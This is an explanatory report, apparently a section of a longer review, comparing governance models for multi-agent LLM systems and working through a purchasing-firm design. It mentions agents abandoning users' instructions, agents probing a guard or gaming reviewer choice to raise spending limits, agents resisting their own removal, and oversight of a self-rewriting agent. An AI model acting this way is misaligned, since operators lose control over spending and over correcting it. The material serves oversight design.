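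### What error amplification measures

A frequently cited result of the scaling study is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a centralised group whose lead checks the work. The study defines amplification in two ways. At the level of tasks, it is the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

*A* = (1 − *P*(group)) / (1 − *P*(single)),

where *P* is the success rate. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are the other kind, which the study estimates from the tokens in agents' logs. They represent the extra work that failures between agents cause.

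These figures can't be ratios of failure rates. A single agent failed 53 percent of the time on average, so even a group that always failed would have a ratio of only 1.9. The task-level ratio for independent agents was about 1.2. The log-based figure is also hard to interpret, because independent agents never coordinate and so the study counts no coordination failures among them.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) gives a simple model of why checking helps. Suppose *n* workers each do part of a task, and each makes an error with probability *p*. Without a check, any one error makes the result wrong, which for small *p* happens with probability of about *np*, or *n* times the error rate of one worker. If a checker catches a share *d* of the errors, the probability falls to about *np*(1 − *d*), so the check reduces the amplification factor from *n* to *n*(1 − *d*).

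Putting the two published figures into this model gives

1 − *d* = 4.4 / 17.2 ≈ 0.26,

so *d* is about 0.74, as if the lead caught three errors in four. Banu warns against reading the figures this literally, and the model itself shows why. Amplification in the model can't exceed the number of workers, and the independent groups had three. The scaling study also measured factual errors directly. Compared with a single agent, they rose by 4.6 percent in independent groups and fell by an average of 22.7 percent in groups that checked one another's work or had a lead to check it. By the same calculation, that makes *d* only about 0.26.

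In Banu's example, three agents each write part of a software change, and each errs 10 percent of the time. Without review, the change is faulty 27 percent of the time. A reviewer that catches half of the errors reduces this to 14 percent. A single agent that wrote all three parts would have the same three chances to err, so the 27 percent comes from the amount of work rather than from dividing it.

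### Where to put the checks

In *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?*, Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee compared three places to check agents' work, using the same 50 reading-comprehension questions. In each version, three agents classified the question, found an answer and summarised it, in that order. The centralised version checked the final answer once. In the distributed version, each agent checked its own output and could try again. The hybrid version skipped checks when the system was confident in the material it had retrieved.

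| Placement | Task completion | Answer relevancy | Transparency | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 22.0 |
| Distributed | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 102.4 |
| Hybrid | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 20.9 |

Checking at every step took nearly five times as long and hardly changed task completion. It improved transparency, here meaning how clearly the agents explained their reasoning and use of tools. A clear explanation can help an operator decide when to intervene, but the experiment doesn't show that an intervention would work. A language model scored the agents using the same evaluation software that ran the checks, so agents that could retry after a failed check may have had an advantage.

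### A company hierarchy against a flat group

*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares a hierarchy with a flat group that has the same roles. In the hierarchy, three executives plan the work, a drafter and a reviewer carry it out with help from a specialist if necessary, and a final layer produces the answer and checks its format. In the flat group, the same agents discuss the question as equals. The benchmarks test combining facts from several paragraphs (MuSiQue), reasoning about long stories (MuSR), and reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions (SQuAD 2.0). Each score is an average over repeated runs, followed by the standard deviation.

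| Benchmark | Model | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | GPT-5 mini | 50.3 ± 2.5 | 69.0 ± 1.7 |
| MuSiQue | GPT-OSS-120B | 48.4 ± 1.6 | 57.6 ± 2.0 |
| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6 ± 0.1 | 32.6 ± 14.7 |
| MuSR | GPT-5 mini | 62.5 ± 5.8 | 64.8 ± 2.9 |
| MuSR | GPT-OSS-120B | 69.0 ± 1.5 | 59.5 ± 1.1 |
| MuSR | Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4 ± 1.1 | 34.0 ± 0.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-5 mini | 28.8 ± 3.1 | 63.4 ± 1.5 |
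| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-OSS-120B | 31.1 ± 0.0 | 63.1 ± 1.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 ± 2.9 | 44.8 ± 3.0 |

The hierarchy scored higher than the flat group in seven of the nine comparisons and used 46 to 79 percent fewer tokens in all nine. Part of the saving came from the executives' ability to give an easy question to the drafter alone, whereas the flat group always involved everyone.

The hierarchies made large gains on SQuAD 2.0 because they declined to answer 19 to 37 percent of the questions that had no answer, while flat groups almost never declined. This is useful behaviour, but adding a sentence to the flat groups' prompt might have produced some of it too. The hierarchies also beat a single agent every time, but used 4 to 22 times as many tokens.

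### Letting agents choose their roles

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) tested an arrangement that fixes the order in which agents work but lets them choose what to do. It compared this with the two arrangements it falls between: a coordinator that assigns every role, and a fully autonomous group whose agents all choose at once, knowing only what roles they took in earlier tasks. With eight agents running on GPT-4.1 mini, the fixed order scored 0.724, the coordinator 0.640 and the autonomous group 0.503. The fixed order also beat the coordinator by 12 to 14 percent with three stronger models.

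The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting agents choose their roles. Under the fixed order, each agent reads the finished work of those before it, while the coordinator's agents work in parallel without seeing one another's results. Dochkina also attributes the advantage to this access to earlier work. The fixed order is slower, since the sixteenth agent has to wait for the other fifteen. All the tasks were synthetic, and a language model judged the answers.

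In a separate comparison, removing fixed roles raised the score by 3.5 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and lowered it by 9.6 percent with GLM-5. Dochkina concludes that only strong models benefit from organising themselves. Two models are too few to establish how strong a model must be to benefit, but this is another case where changing the model reverses which arrangement scores higher.

### Building a game with up to 80 agents

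Changing the governance model had its largest effect in an experiment in Anthropic's August 2026 study. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. Some groups were told to form teams as they wished. Others were given a list of teams to form, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers. In a third version, one agent was the CEO and the rest were told to take assignments from it.

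The three versions made little difference, and every group produced a bad game, but agents coordinated very differently depending on the model. With 80 agents, groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 sets of code changes but merged few of them into the game, often because the changes conflicted. Groups running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both merged a high share of their changes and did real work on shared files.

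Governance may still matter, because all three arrangements existed only as text in the prompt, and nothing in the software stopped an agent from ignoring the CEO. By contrast, when Cursor changed its designs, it changed what its agents could see and whom they could contact. All the games were also bad, which left little room for one arrangement to do better than another. The experiment is better evidence that instructions alone can't make up for a model that coordinates badly. Emergence World also supports this, since its towns had identical voting systems but ended very differently.

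### The evidence on the trade-off

The first half of the common claim is that predictable designs are brittle. Of these comparisons, only *OrgAgent* reports how much results varied across runs for two rival arrangements on the same tasks. The hierarchy varied less in five of the nine cases and the flat group in four. With Llama on MuSiQue, the hierarchy had a standard deviation of 14.7 points, compared with 0.1 for the flat group, so a hierarchy evidently doesn't guarantee predictable results.

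Some fixed designs are more brittle than others. Replacing the model changes the conditions that a design has to cope with, so the ratio from the first section applies. When Fei and colleagues replaced MiniMax with Gemini in three designs whose stages were fixed in advance, the Tang design kept 31 percent of its PinchBench score, the Mongol pipeline 78 percent and the Qin-Han pipeline 82 percent. The Tang design depended on the model in one more way, because its gate had to distinguish good work from bad and its planner had to produce work that passed the gate.

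Dochkina tested changed conditions more directly, with mixed results. In one set of experiments, groups with fixed roles scored 0.84 on an index of resilience to shocks, while groups whose hierarchy formed during the work scored 0.96, which fits the claim. In another, the group with a coordinator scored 0.77 and the fully autonomous group 0.59, which contradicts it. The group with a fixed order and free choice of roles scored higher than both, at 0.83. Groups of 32 agents recovered within one round after losing an agent or having a quarter of their models replaced, but losing one agent in 32 is a mild shock.

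The second half of the claim, that adaptive designs are hard to control, remains almost untested. None of these comparisons measured whether agents stopped or changed course when told to partway through a task. Anthropic argues that gaining the benefits of autonomy reduces oversight, citing the agents that settled their conflict over a server with a contest and abandoned their users' instructions. No operator tried to intervene in those episodes, so they show only what agents may do when left alone. The guard in the POLIS experiments comes closer to a test of control, but it only enforced a limit set in advance.

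The evidence therefore suggests that a design becomes brittle where it relies on a particular model's judgement or on tasks with a particular structure, as both fixed and adaptive designs can. It doesn't establish the trade-off as a general rule.

The purchasing firm could test the whole claim on its own requests. It would give a fixed pipeline and a lead agent with a revisable plan the same model, tools and token budget, and apply the tests from the first section to both.

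## What companies deploy and what researchers study

Many companies choose a governance model without running such a test. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams whose agents already served real users. Fifteen of the teams had no fixed set of test tasks and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests.

A common claim is that companies choose hierarchical and prescriptive designs, while academics study democratic, economic and emergent ones. If that were true, most practical experience would be with the first two models and most experimental results would be about the other three, so an operator could rarely check practical experience against experimental results.

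### Agents in production

Pan and colleagues gathered their data between April and November 2025. Besides the interviews, they ran an online survey that drew 306 valid responses from people who build agents. Their main analysis covers the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so the individual figures are based on smaller samples.

| Finding | Share | Sample |
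|---|---|---|
| Developers define the sequence of tasks beforehand | 80% | 20 interviewed teams |
| The agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 surveyed systems |
| The agent runs fewer than five steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 surveyed systems |
| People evaluate the output | 74% | 31 surveyed systems |
| A language model evaluates the output | 52% | 31 surveyed systems |

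The 80 percent figure is good evidence of prescriptive governance. One of the 16 systems handles insurance approvals. Its agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. It decides how to carry out each step but can't change the sequence. Only one of the 20 teams let its agents explore without such constraints, and it did so in a sandbox with strict automated checks.

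The 74 percent figure includes every system that uses human evaluation at all, because respondents could select several methods. Pan and colleagues describe these systems as depending primarily on human evaluation, but the figure doesn't show that.

The study gives much less evidence on hierarchical governance because it doesn't report how many systems had a lead agent. Some of the 20 were single agents. Among surveyed systems, 59 percent used more than one model, but this doesn't show how many had more than one agent, since a single agent can call several models.

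The teams came largely from the researchers' professional networks and events about agents, and most were in the Americas. Even if the 20 had been a random sample, the true share of predefined workflows could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 percent.

### Surveys from 2026

Agents have since become more common at work, but most people still use them one at a time. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026 and found that 59 percent used agents at work, up from 31 percent in the company's 2025 survey. Sixty-nine percent reported using a single agent, 17 percent several specialised agents, and 16 percent several overlapping or coordinated ones. People who don't use a vote or a market therefore usually use one agent rather than a hierarchy, so they have no group to govern. Sixty-three percent rarely or never let agents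 run entirely on autopilot.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) reported similar findings from interviews at 12 companies. Seven companies used AI in production only as an assistant, for work such as writing and explaining code. Four gave agents bounded tasks such as reviewing code or analysing faults, and one had reached the next level on the study's scale. None reported either of the two highest levels.

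Surveys of managers suggest that agents have more freedom. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. In an August survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents, 56 percent either let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone or were preparing to do so within a year, down from 75 percent in July (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*). Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect a change in who answered.

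Companies that want control over their agents don't always have it. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 21 percent of enterprises could not stop an agent's excess spending in real time. If the purchasing firm were one of them, it would struggle to control its agents' spending, the thing it most needs to control, even if it had strictly fixed their workflow.

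### Frameworks, advice and Microsoft's draft code

Developers can build agents with a framework, a package of ready-made code whose defaults may influence the design. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) gives one-line descriptions of 15 open-source frameworks. MetaGPT assigns roles according to standard operating procedures, crewAI coordinates tasks by role, and LangGraph connects agents in a graph. These descriptions seem closest to prescriptive governance, since designers typically set roles and routes before the agents run. AutoGen, which Microsoft has since replaced, organised agents around conversation.

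A framework's design reveals little about what people build with it. LangChain and its companion LangGraph were the most used frameworks in the survey by Pan and colleagues, at 25 percent. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) also used LangGraph, to study how coordination emerges among 8 to 512 agents. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 17 had built their systems without an outside framework because they wanted flexibility, simpler code or compliance with security policies.

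Coding products offer more direct evidence of hierarchy. *MarketBench* (2026), which tests agents as bidders in a market, notes that commercial coding agents rely on central software to route subtasks and handle retries. Anthropic likewise recommends starting with a lead agent.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues give a reason for this preference in their November 2026 review, *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*. They judge hierarchical supervision the easiest pattern to fit into companies' existing oversight of software services, because it concentrates responsibility and makes oversight manageable. When agents work as peers, an auditor has more trouble tracing who contributed what. Pipelines are often easier to evaluate because each stage has a defined output. The review is an argument based on existing documents and research, not a measurement, and seven of its eight authors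 work at Microsoft, which develops its own agent framework.

Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around a rule. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the code was a kind of constitution for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

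The code is prescriptive, but it governs how each model behaves rather than how a group makes decisions, so an operator could still have models that follow it vote or bid. If a guard blocked an order, a purchasing agent that followed the code would stop instead of trying the supplier's own website. The draft is evidence of what Microsoft wants rather than what it deploys, because the company had not yet used it in training.

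### What researchers study

There appears to be no count of papers or products by these five governance models. The nearest count of research systems is two years old. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, listed 52 systems of collaborating language models by how each group reached decisions. Their list gives these totals:

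| How the group decides | Systems |
|---|---|
| One agent decides (in one case, a small group of agents) | 23 |
| Vote or consensus | 13 |
| Fixed line of stages, with no group decision | 5 |
| Social simulation, with no group decision | 5 |
| Decentralised team, with no group decision | 3 |
| Humans decide | 2 |
| The option with the highest total benefit wins | 1 |

Twenty-eight systems have a single decider or a fixed sequence of stages, more than half of the total and over twice as many as those that vote. This contradicts the claim about academics, at least for the early systems. However, these categories only loosely match the five models. For example, a single decider may be a judge that rules on a debate but, unlike a lead agent, assigns no work. Some of the systems also came from companies, including Microsoft's AutoGen.

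Researchers still study hierarchies. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) deals specifically with groups under a lead agent. *SPD-RAG* (2026) gives each document its own agent under a coordinator, and cites an earlier hierarchy of up to 590 agents. Research on formal norms goes back even further, to the social laws that Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed for robots in 1995. Researchers also work on voting, markets and emergent conventions, so the claim that academics study only three of the five models is wrong.

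*Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás, 2026) examined 5,435 GitHub software projects, drawn from a set of 116,211, for mechanisms that guide or limit agents, such as rule files and executable specifications. An estimated 21.7 percent of all the projects had at least one, compared with 65.3 percent of the most visible projects. In 150 projects with rule files, the files almost always stated some norm, but only a minority set out how much autonomy an agent should have in different circumstances. The study did not count votes or bids, so it can't show how common prescriptive governance is compared with the other models.

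*Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito et al., 2026) analysed 138 conference talks by practitioners from September 2024 to September 2025. The talks describe supervisors and predefined workflows, but also swarms, teams that change their membership as they work, and groups of evaluators that decide by majority. The paper doesn't report how many talks mentioned each pattern.

### Deployment and experiment

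Companies have run some of the largest tests of democratic, economic and emergent governance, the models they supposedly ignore. Emergence AI built simulated towns where agents voted on rules. Anthropic let agents trade employees' belongings and ran a search for software flaws in which agents chose their own specialities. Cursor's system of hundreds of workers is weaker evidence of this because it was still hierarchical.

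Apart from the trade in belongings, these counterexamples were experiments whose failure would have done little harm to outsiders, and even the trade involved only small sums. This suggests that the divide is more between deployment and experiment than between industry and academia. In Pan and colleagues' survey, research prototypes also ran many more steps than deployed systems before a person intervened. They think developers explore autonomy early and reduce it when they deploy. It is also possible that systems with long unsupervised runs are less likely to be deployed.

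The two explanations are hard to separate completely because universities rarely run agents for paying customers. A proper test would compare university and company systems at the same stage. Until someone makes that comparison, the best evidence is that companies behave differently in their experiments than in their products.

Some deployed systems don't fit this line either. One exception is the majority voting described in practitioners' talks, although a vote among evaluators can be a single step in a fixed workflow. Moltbook is a larger exception because it is a public site whose agents have many owners. The agents' upvotes and downvotes determine how prominently posts appear, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). More respondents in the Stack Overflow survey wanted to use OpenClaw, the program behind many of those agents, than any other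 agent framework.

Unlike a typical company product, Moltbook has no customers who depend on its agents to finish a task. How much harm a failure causes, and to whom, may therefore predict the governance model better than the type of organisation or the stage of development, though no study has tested this.

### Why deployed designs are stricter

The best-supported cause is the need for repeatable results. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 11 of 29 respondents ranked technical performance, a category that includes reliability, as their greatest challenge. Interviewed teams also said they had deliberately limited their agents' autonomy to keep production stable. In *AlphaEval* (2026), 16 of 27 companies connected with a startup accelerator reported unstable or inconsistent output.

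These answers show what companies want but don't prove that stricter designs deliver it. Seven of the 27 companies had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product, so they would struggle to tell whether a fixed workflow had made it more reliable. Some teams also told Pan and colleagues that a fixed workflow built around an older model could break with a newer one, so they kept running both models.

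Some evidence supports cost as a second cause, but it mainly explains why companies use one agent instead of a group. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which a single agent with the same tools and information often matched or beat a group for much less money. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, reports that companies such as Adobe and Salesforce have learned to get value from agents through fewer, more targeted deployments.

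Cost is a weaker explanation for choosing a hierarchy over a vote. A vote among three copies of an agent uses about three times as many tokens as one agent, which is at the low end of the three to ten times that Anthropic measured for multi-agent systems. The share of Stack Overflow survey respondents who considered cost a barrier also fell from 53 to 38 percent in a year. Teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed called running costs negligible compared with the salaries of the experts whose work the agents supported.

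The effect of liability and audits is mostly inferred. If an agent in the purchasing firm orders the wrong machine, it is easier to settle who should pay when a log records which agent was responsible and which human approved the order. This is harder when the error comes from a convention that formed over thousands of messages, because no one agent or person created it. Xiong and colleagues' reasoning supports this inference, as does Pan and colleagues' finding that customer-facing agents had especially strict workflows, with mandatory human approval at critical steps.

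However, only one of the 29 respondents ranked transparency and governance, which includes accountability, as the greatest challenge. Five chose compliance and user trust. Strict designs may already have made accountability easier to handle, or companies may worry about it less than expected. Comparing companies that face different legal duties would help show which explanation is right. *Agentic AI in Industry* recorded which of its companies were regulated, but 12 are too few for a reliable comparison.

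The effect of research incentives is also an inference. Journals and conferences reward new ideas, and a new voting rule may look more original than another pipeline. Zhao and colleagues, for example, cited the lack of variety in existing systems as a reason to test ten decision methods. But their count shows that many earlier researchers had chosen a single decider, so the incentive to be original can't have had a very strong effect.

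Researchers can also let a simulation fail, because a failure may be worth publishing. Emergence AI learned something even from a simulated town where every agent died. A company would be unlikely to use the same arrangement to handle customers' orders without first limiting what the agents could do.

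## Choosing and combining models for a particular system

An operator can choose a governance model by answering six questions in order, with earlier answers taking priority over later ones. For example, a lead agent may suit the work, but a firm can't put one in charge of agents it doesn't own. The order is a practical suggestion based on the evidence so far, and no experiment has tested the whole procedure.

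| Question | Answer | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the agents? | One organisation | Any of the five models |
| | Several, with shared rules | Economic governance within prescriptive rules that the owners accept |
| | Several, with no shared rules | Prescriptive limits on the firm's own agents |
| Can anyone undo the action? | No | Prescriptive governance, with a guard |
| | Yes | Whatever the later answers favour |
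| Does the work divide into independent parts? | Yes | Hierarchical governance, or economic if workers know their own costs best |
| | No | A single agent, or a fixed line of stages |
| Can someone check for errors cheaply? | Yes | Emergent or hierarchical governance, with a check on the result |
| | No | A vote on narrow questions, and a human for the rest |
| Do the agents share a model? | Yes | Emergent governance, for settling who does what |
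| | No | Democratic governance, for judgements |
| How fast do conditions change? | More slowly than designers can revise the rules | Prescriptive governance |
| | Faster than that | A lead agent with a revisable plan, or prices |

### Who owns the agents

Ownership is the first consideration because it limits what an operator can impose. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

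Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can use any of the five models. It can require a fixed format for handoffs, narrow an agent's authority at each delegation, and recheck that authority before every sensitive action. It can also use recursive shutdown, in which stopping a lead agent stops every agent it started.

Under federated governance, agents with different owners interact under rules negotiated by the owners or set by a mediator, such as a marketplace. An agreement can define shared terms, standards of conduct and a way to settle disputes. Shared infrastructure can enforce message formats, keep a log that nobody can secretly alter, and pause trading when prices move suspiciously. Each owner controls only its own agents, so bids and prices are the natural way to allocate work between owners. The owners could vote on changes to the shared rules.

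In open environments, agents have no common authority. A firm can restrict its agents to a few safe actions or join voluntary standards for identity and reputation. The infrastructure for those standards is immature, and votes and reputation scores mean little if one person can act through many agents. On Moltbook, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each.

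A firm can move to another tier without noticing. If a supplier starts using an agent to answer emails, the firm's system now includes an agent that the firm doesn't control.

In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* announced a paper on principles and thresholds for governing multi-agent AI, based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution. The paper proposes identifying agents, evaluating how they interact, monitoring them continuously, reporting incidents early, and rewarding responsible behaviour through tools such as insurance and liability. A single firm can do much of this for its own agents, but once other owners' agents join the system, the firm depends on those owners for standard agent IDs and shared incident reports.

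### What the work is like

*Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends stricter limits on authority for irreversible actions, such as sending an email, than for reversible ones, such as drafting it. A lead agent or a vote that is right 99 percent of the time still makes, on average, one irreversible mistake in every hundred irreversible actions. A guard can rule out some of these mistakes. A firm can also make some actions reversible, for example by having its bank hold each payment for a day so that the firm can cancel mistakes.

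A task's complexity doesn't determine whether it divides into independent parts. Kim and colleagues scored their benchmarks for complexity on a scale from 0 to 1. Financial analysis scored 0.41 and crafting items in Minecraft 0.42, yet a lead agent greatly improved results on the first and worsened them on the second. To see how its own work divides, a firm can list the steps of a typical request and mark those that need another step's result. In the purchasing firm, requests from different employees are independent, but the steps within one request are not, which is another reason to give each worker a whole request.

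The value of a check depends on what an error would cost. Suppose each order has a probability *p* of containing an error that would cost *L*, and a check catches a share *d* of errors. The check is worth making if its cost *c* satisfies

*c* < *dpL*.

If there is a 2 percent chance of a $500 error and a check catches three errors in four, the check is worth at most 0.75 × 0.02 × $500 = $7.50. Software can compare a price with a quote for far less than that, so the firm can let agents work as they like and check the result. Judging whether an unfamiliar supplier is honest costs more, and a vote or human review is better used there.

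Agents that share a model can be good at agreeing on who does what. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents exchanged rankings of their preferred goals, then decided separately how to resolve any clashes. If they disagreed, they decided separately once more, and a random draw settled any remaining disagreement. Copies of Qwen2.5-VL agreed in the first round 95.9 percent of the time, although their rankings produced more clashes than those of some other models.

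Copies of the same model are also poor reviewers of one another's work because they are so similar, and even different models share many errors. Reviewers should therefore see different information as well as use different models.

The last question is whether the firm can revise its procedures as fast as its conditions change. If catalogues change every week and the firm needs a month to revise a procedure, the procedure will usually be out of date. *Intelligent AI Delegation* applies contingency theory, which comes from the study of human organisations and holds that no single structure is always best. Stable conditions suit rigid, hierarchical checks, while uncertain ones call for adaptive coordination, with humans stepping in when a problem arises instead of at fixed points.

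An operator can choose a level of central control between full and none. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes a setting, *d*, that runs from 0, where a central controller makes every decision, to 1, where the working agents coordinate among themselves. A cautious operator could start near 0 and raise the setting as its agents pass tests.

### Combining models in layers

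The six questions will often give different answers for different decisions, so most systems need more than one model. A designer can give each model the job it suits best:

1. Hard limits, enforced by a guard, cover irreversible actions.
2. A lead agent tracks every task, so that a human always has one place to ask about progress.
3. Bids allocate work among agents that know their own workload.
4. Votes settle narrow judgements that software can't check.
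5. Agents coordinate freely inside a shared workspace where nothing they write can trigger a payment or a message to outsiders.

Agents can waste a lot of effort even in a closed workspace. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which an agent invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the rest took the file as proof that the list had existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. A label on each file showing who made it, and from what evidence, would have made the mistake easier to spot.

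Layers will sometimes conflict. The reviewers might vote for a purchase that exceeds the spending limit, or the lead might want to buy something that the reviewers rejected. The safest general rule is that any layer with authority over an action can block it, and no other layer can override the block. The lead can decline to buy a laptop that the reviewers approved, but it can't buy one that they rejected; otherwise their vote wouldn't constrain the lead. Only a human can lift a block, and the operator's stop order overrides everything.

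This rule makes the system safer but slower. If four layers each wrongly block 3 percent of good orders, and their errors are independent, only about 89 percent of good orders (0.97⁴) go through. The firm should therefore limit each layer to the decisions assigned to it. A human should also rule on blocked orders by a set deadline, since delay can do harm too, as the broken cooling unit showed.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) sets four requirements for the rules in the top layer. They should bind every agent, whoever built it, and control how lower rules change. They should also be harder to amend than ordinary rules, and something separate from the agents should enforce them. A spending limit that exists only in the lead agent's prompt does not meet the last requirement, because nothing outside the agents enforces it.

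### Changing the arrangement while it runs

An operator can decide in advance which signals should prompt a change. The figures below are examples for the purchasing firm.

| Signal | Trigger | Possible causes | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | Reviewers reject 12 of 50 results, when 5 is normal | Worse work, or a stricter reviewer | A human examines a sample |
| Queue length | An order has waited a full day for approval | A limit that catches too much, or too few approvers | Pause low-priority requests |
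| Disagreement | Reviewers split on 30 percent of votes | A vague question, or missing facts | Send split votes to a human |
| Repeated blocks | The guard refuses the same request twice | An agent looking for a way around the rule, or a badly written rule | Suspend the agent's access to suppliers |

A trigger should be high enough that chance rarely sets it off. If reviewers normally reject 10 percent of results, they will reject 12 or more out of 50 by chance about 0.3 percent of the time. At 200 orders a week, that means about one false alarm every year and a half. The firm should also set a lower level for returning to normal, such as six rejections in 50, or the system may keep switching back and forth.

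Software can safely tighten the rules by itself, but only a named human should loosen them. A mistaken pause only delays work, but raising a spending limit by mistake can lose the firm money it never recovers. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of humans and AI agents, warns that organisations under pressure tend to delegate more and more. It recommends a register of what the team has delegated, why, and how well it has gone, so that taking work back from an agent becomes routine.

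Agents can propose changes, but they may be poor judges of changes that affect their own group. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents sharing a scarce resource wrote laws as computer code and voted on them. They passed only one of 91 proposals to expel two or more members at once. The agents facing expulsion almost never voted in favour, and the others did so only 18 percent of the time. The purchasing firm therefore shouldn't let its twelve agents decide by vote whether there are too many of them.

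*Relic* (2026) suggests introducing rules in stages, giving them expiry dates and replaying past work under them. The purchasing firm could apply a proposed limit to last month's orders to see which ones it would have blocked. A replay can't show how agents would respond to the new limit, so the firm should try it on a few live requests first.

A system that rewrites its own governance needs some rules that it can't alter, because a series of permitted changes can undo a protection. For example, agents that can't raise their own spending limit might be allowed to choose the reviewers who can, and so get a higher limit by picking reviewers who favor one. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) raises this concern about a blockchain whose participants can vote to change the conditions for approving later changes. It also discusses whether making such rules harder to change creates useful stability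 or harmful rigidity. The risk of rigidity is a reason to protect only a few rules.

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes how such protections worked for a single agent, Hope, that rewrote its own software over 161 days. Hope made most of the 1,085 changes itself. A panel of models reviewed its edits and recently blocked 63.5 percent of attempts. Hope could not raise its spending cap with its ordinary tools. A separate program read the operator's stop command before Hope could, then shut down all of Hope's processes.

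No recorded episode shows Hope resisting shutdown. That is encouraging, but the study followed only one agent and had no comparison without the protections. The purchasing firm already exempts the spending limit, the activity log and the stop order from votes. It should also exempt the payment guard and the list of people who may change any of these.

### The finished purchasing design

The firm owns all twelve agents, and its suppliers are still people. Payments are hard to undo, but requests are independent. Software can easily check totals and prices, but not whether a substitute product is good enough. Prices change daily, and the firm can revise its rules about once a month.

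These answers lead to a design with one lead agent, eight workers and three reviewers. The lead and the workers share a model, and each reviewer runs on a different one.

| Layer | How it works in the firm |
|---|---|
| Stop order | The purchasing manager can freeze the payment account at any time |
| Guard | Holds all orders for a request that totals more than $5,000 until a human approves |
| Lead agent | Announces each request, awards it to a worker and tracks it until delivery |
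| Bids | Workers bid the time at which they expect to finish; each can hold only one urgent request |
| Votes | Two of the three reviewers must accept any substitute product |
| Shared workspace | Workers choose their own labels and keep notes on suppliers, with a source and date for each note |

When an employee requests $9,000 worth of laptops, the lead announces the task and the worker with the earliest finishing time wins it. The worker finds that two suppliers each have half the laptops, one of them in a slightly different model. The reviewers accept the substitute by two votes to one. The worker then submits a plan with two orders of $4,500, and the guard holds both because the planned total exceeds $5,000. If the worker had left the second order out of its plan, the guard would still have stopped that order when the running total passed the limit. Only staff can open a request, so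 a worker can't avoid the limit by splitting one request into two.

The design also handles the two cases where the earlier rule failed. An employee on call can approve the $5,100 cooling unit in the evening. For the two orders of office chairs, software adds up each day's spending with each supplier and alerts the manager if the total exceeds $5,000, but it doesn't block any orders.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* lists seven things a design should settle, including when work ends and what happens after a failure. The firm therefore adds rules for both. A request ends when the employee confirms delivery; otherwise, it returns to the employee after ten working days. A worker that is silent for an hour loses its request, and the lead must check for existing orders before reassigning the work.

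If the lead fails, a simple program takes over. It handles only repeat orders under $500 from approved suppliers, and everything else waits. This follows the Simplex architecture, an older engineering idea in which a system switches from an unverified controller to a verified one when safety is at risk.

### When suppliers' agents join

Suppose the suppliers now start using agents to negotiate and sell. Reid and colleagues give a buyer's procurement agent and a supplier's fulfilment agent as an example of federated governance. Walmart, as a buyer, already uses agents run by the company Pactum to negotiate with its suppliers, who are still human.

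The purchasing firm keeps its internal layers, but none of them can command suppliers' agents. The lead can ask a supplier's agent for a quote but can't assign it work or inspect its records. The firm closes its shared workspace to outsiders, because suppliers could plant favourable notes about themselves. Its agents treat messages from suppliers as information, never as instructions. Suppliers' agents get no vote on whether a substitute is acceptable, since they have an interest in the answer.

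Bids now involve money as well as time. Workers still bid for tasks inside the firm, while suppliers submit sealed prices under a maximum the firm sets. The firm accepts one bid per verified company, so a supplier can't fake competition by entering several agents.

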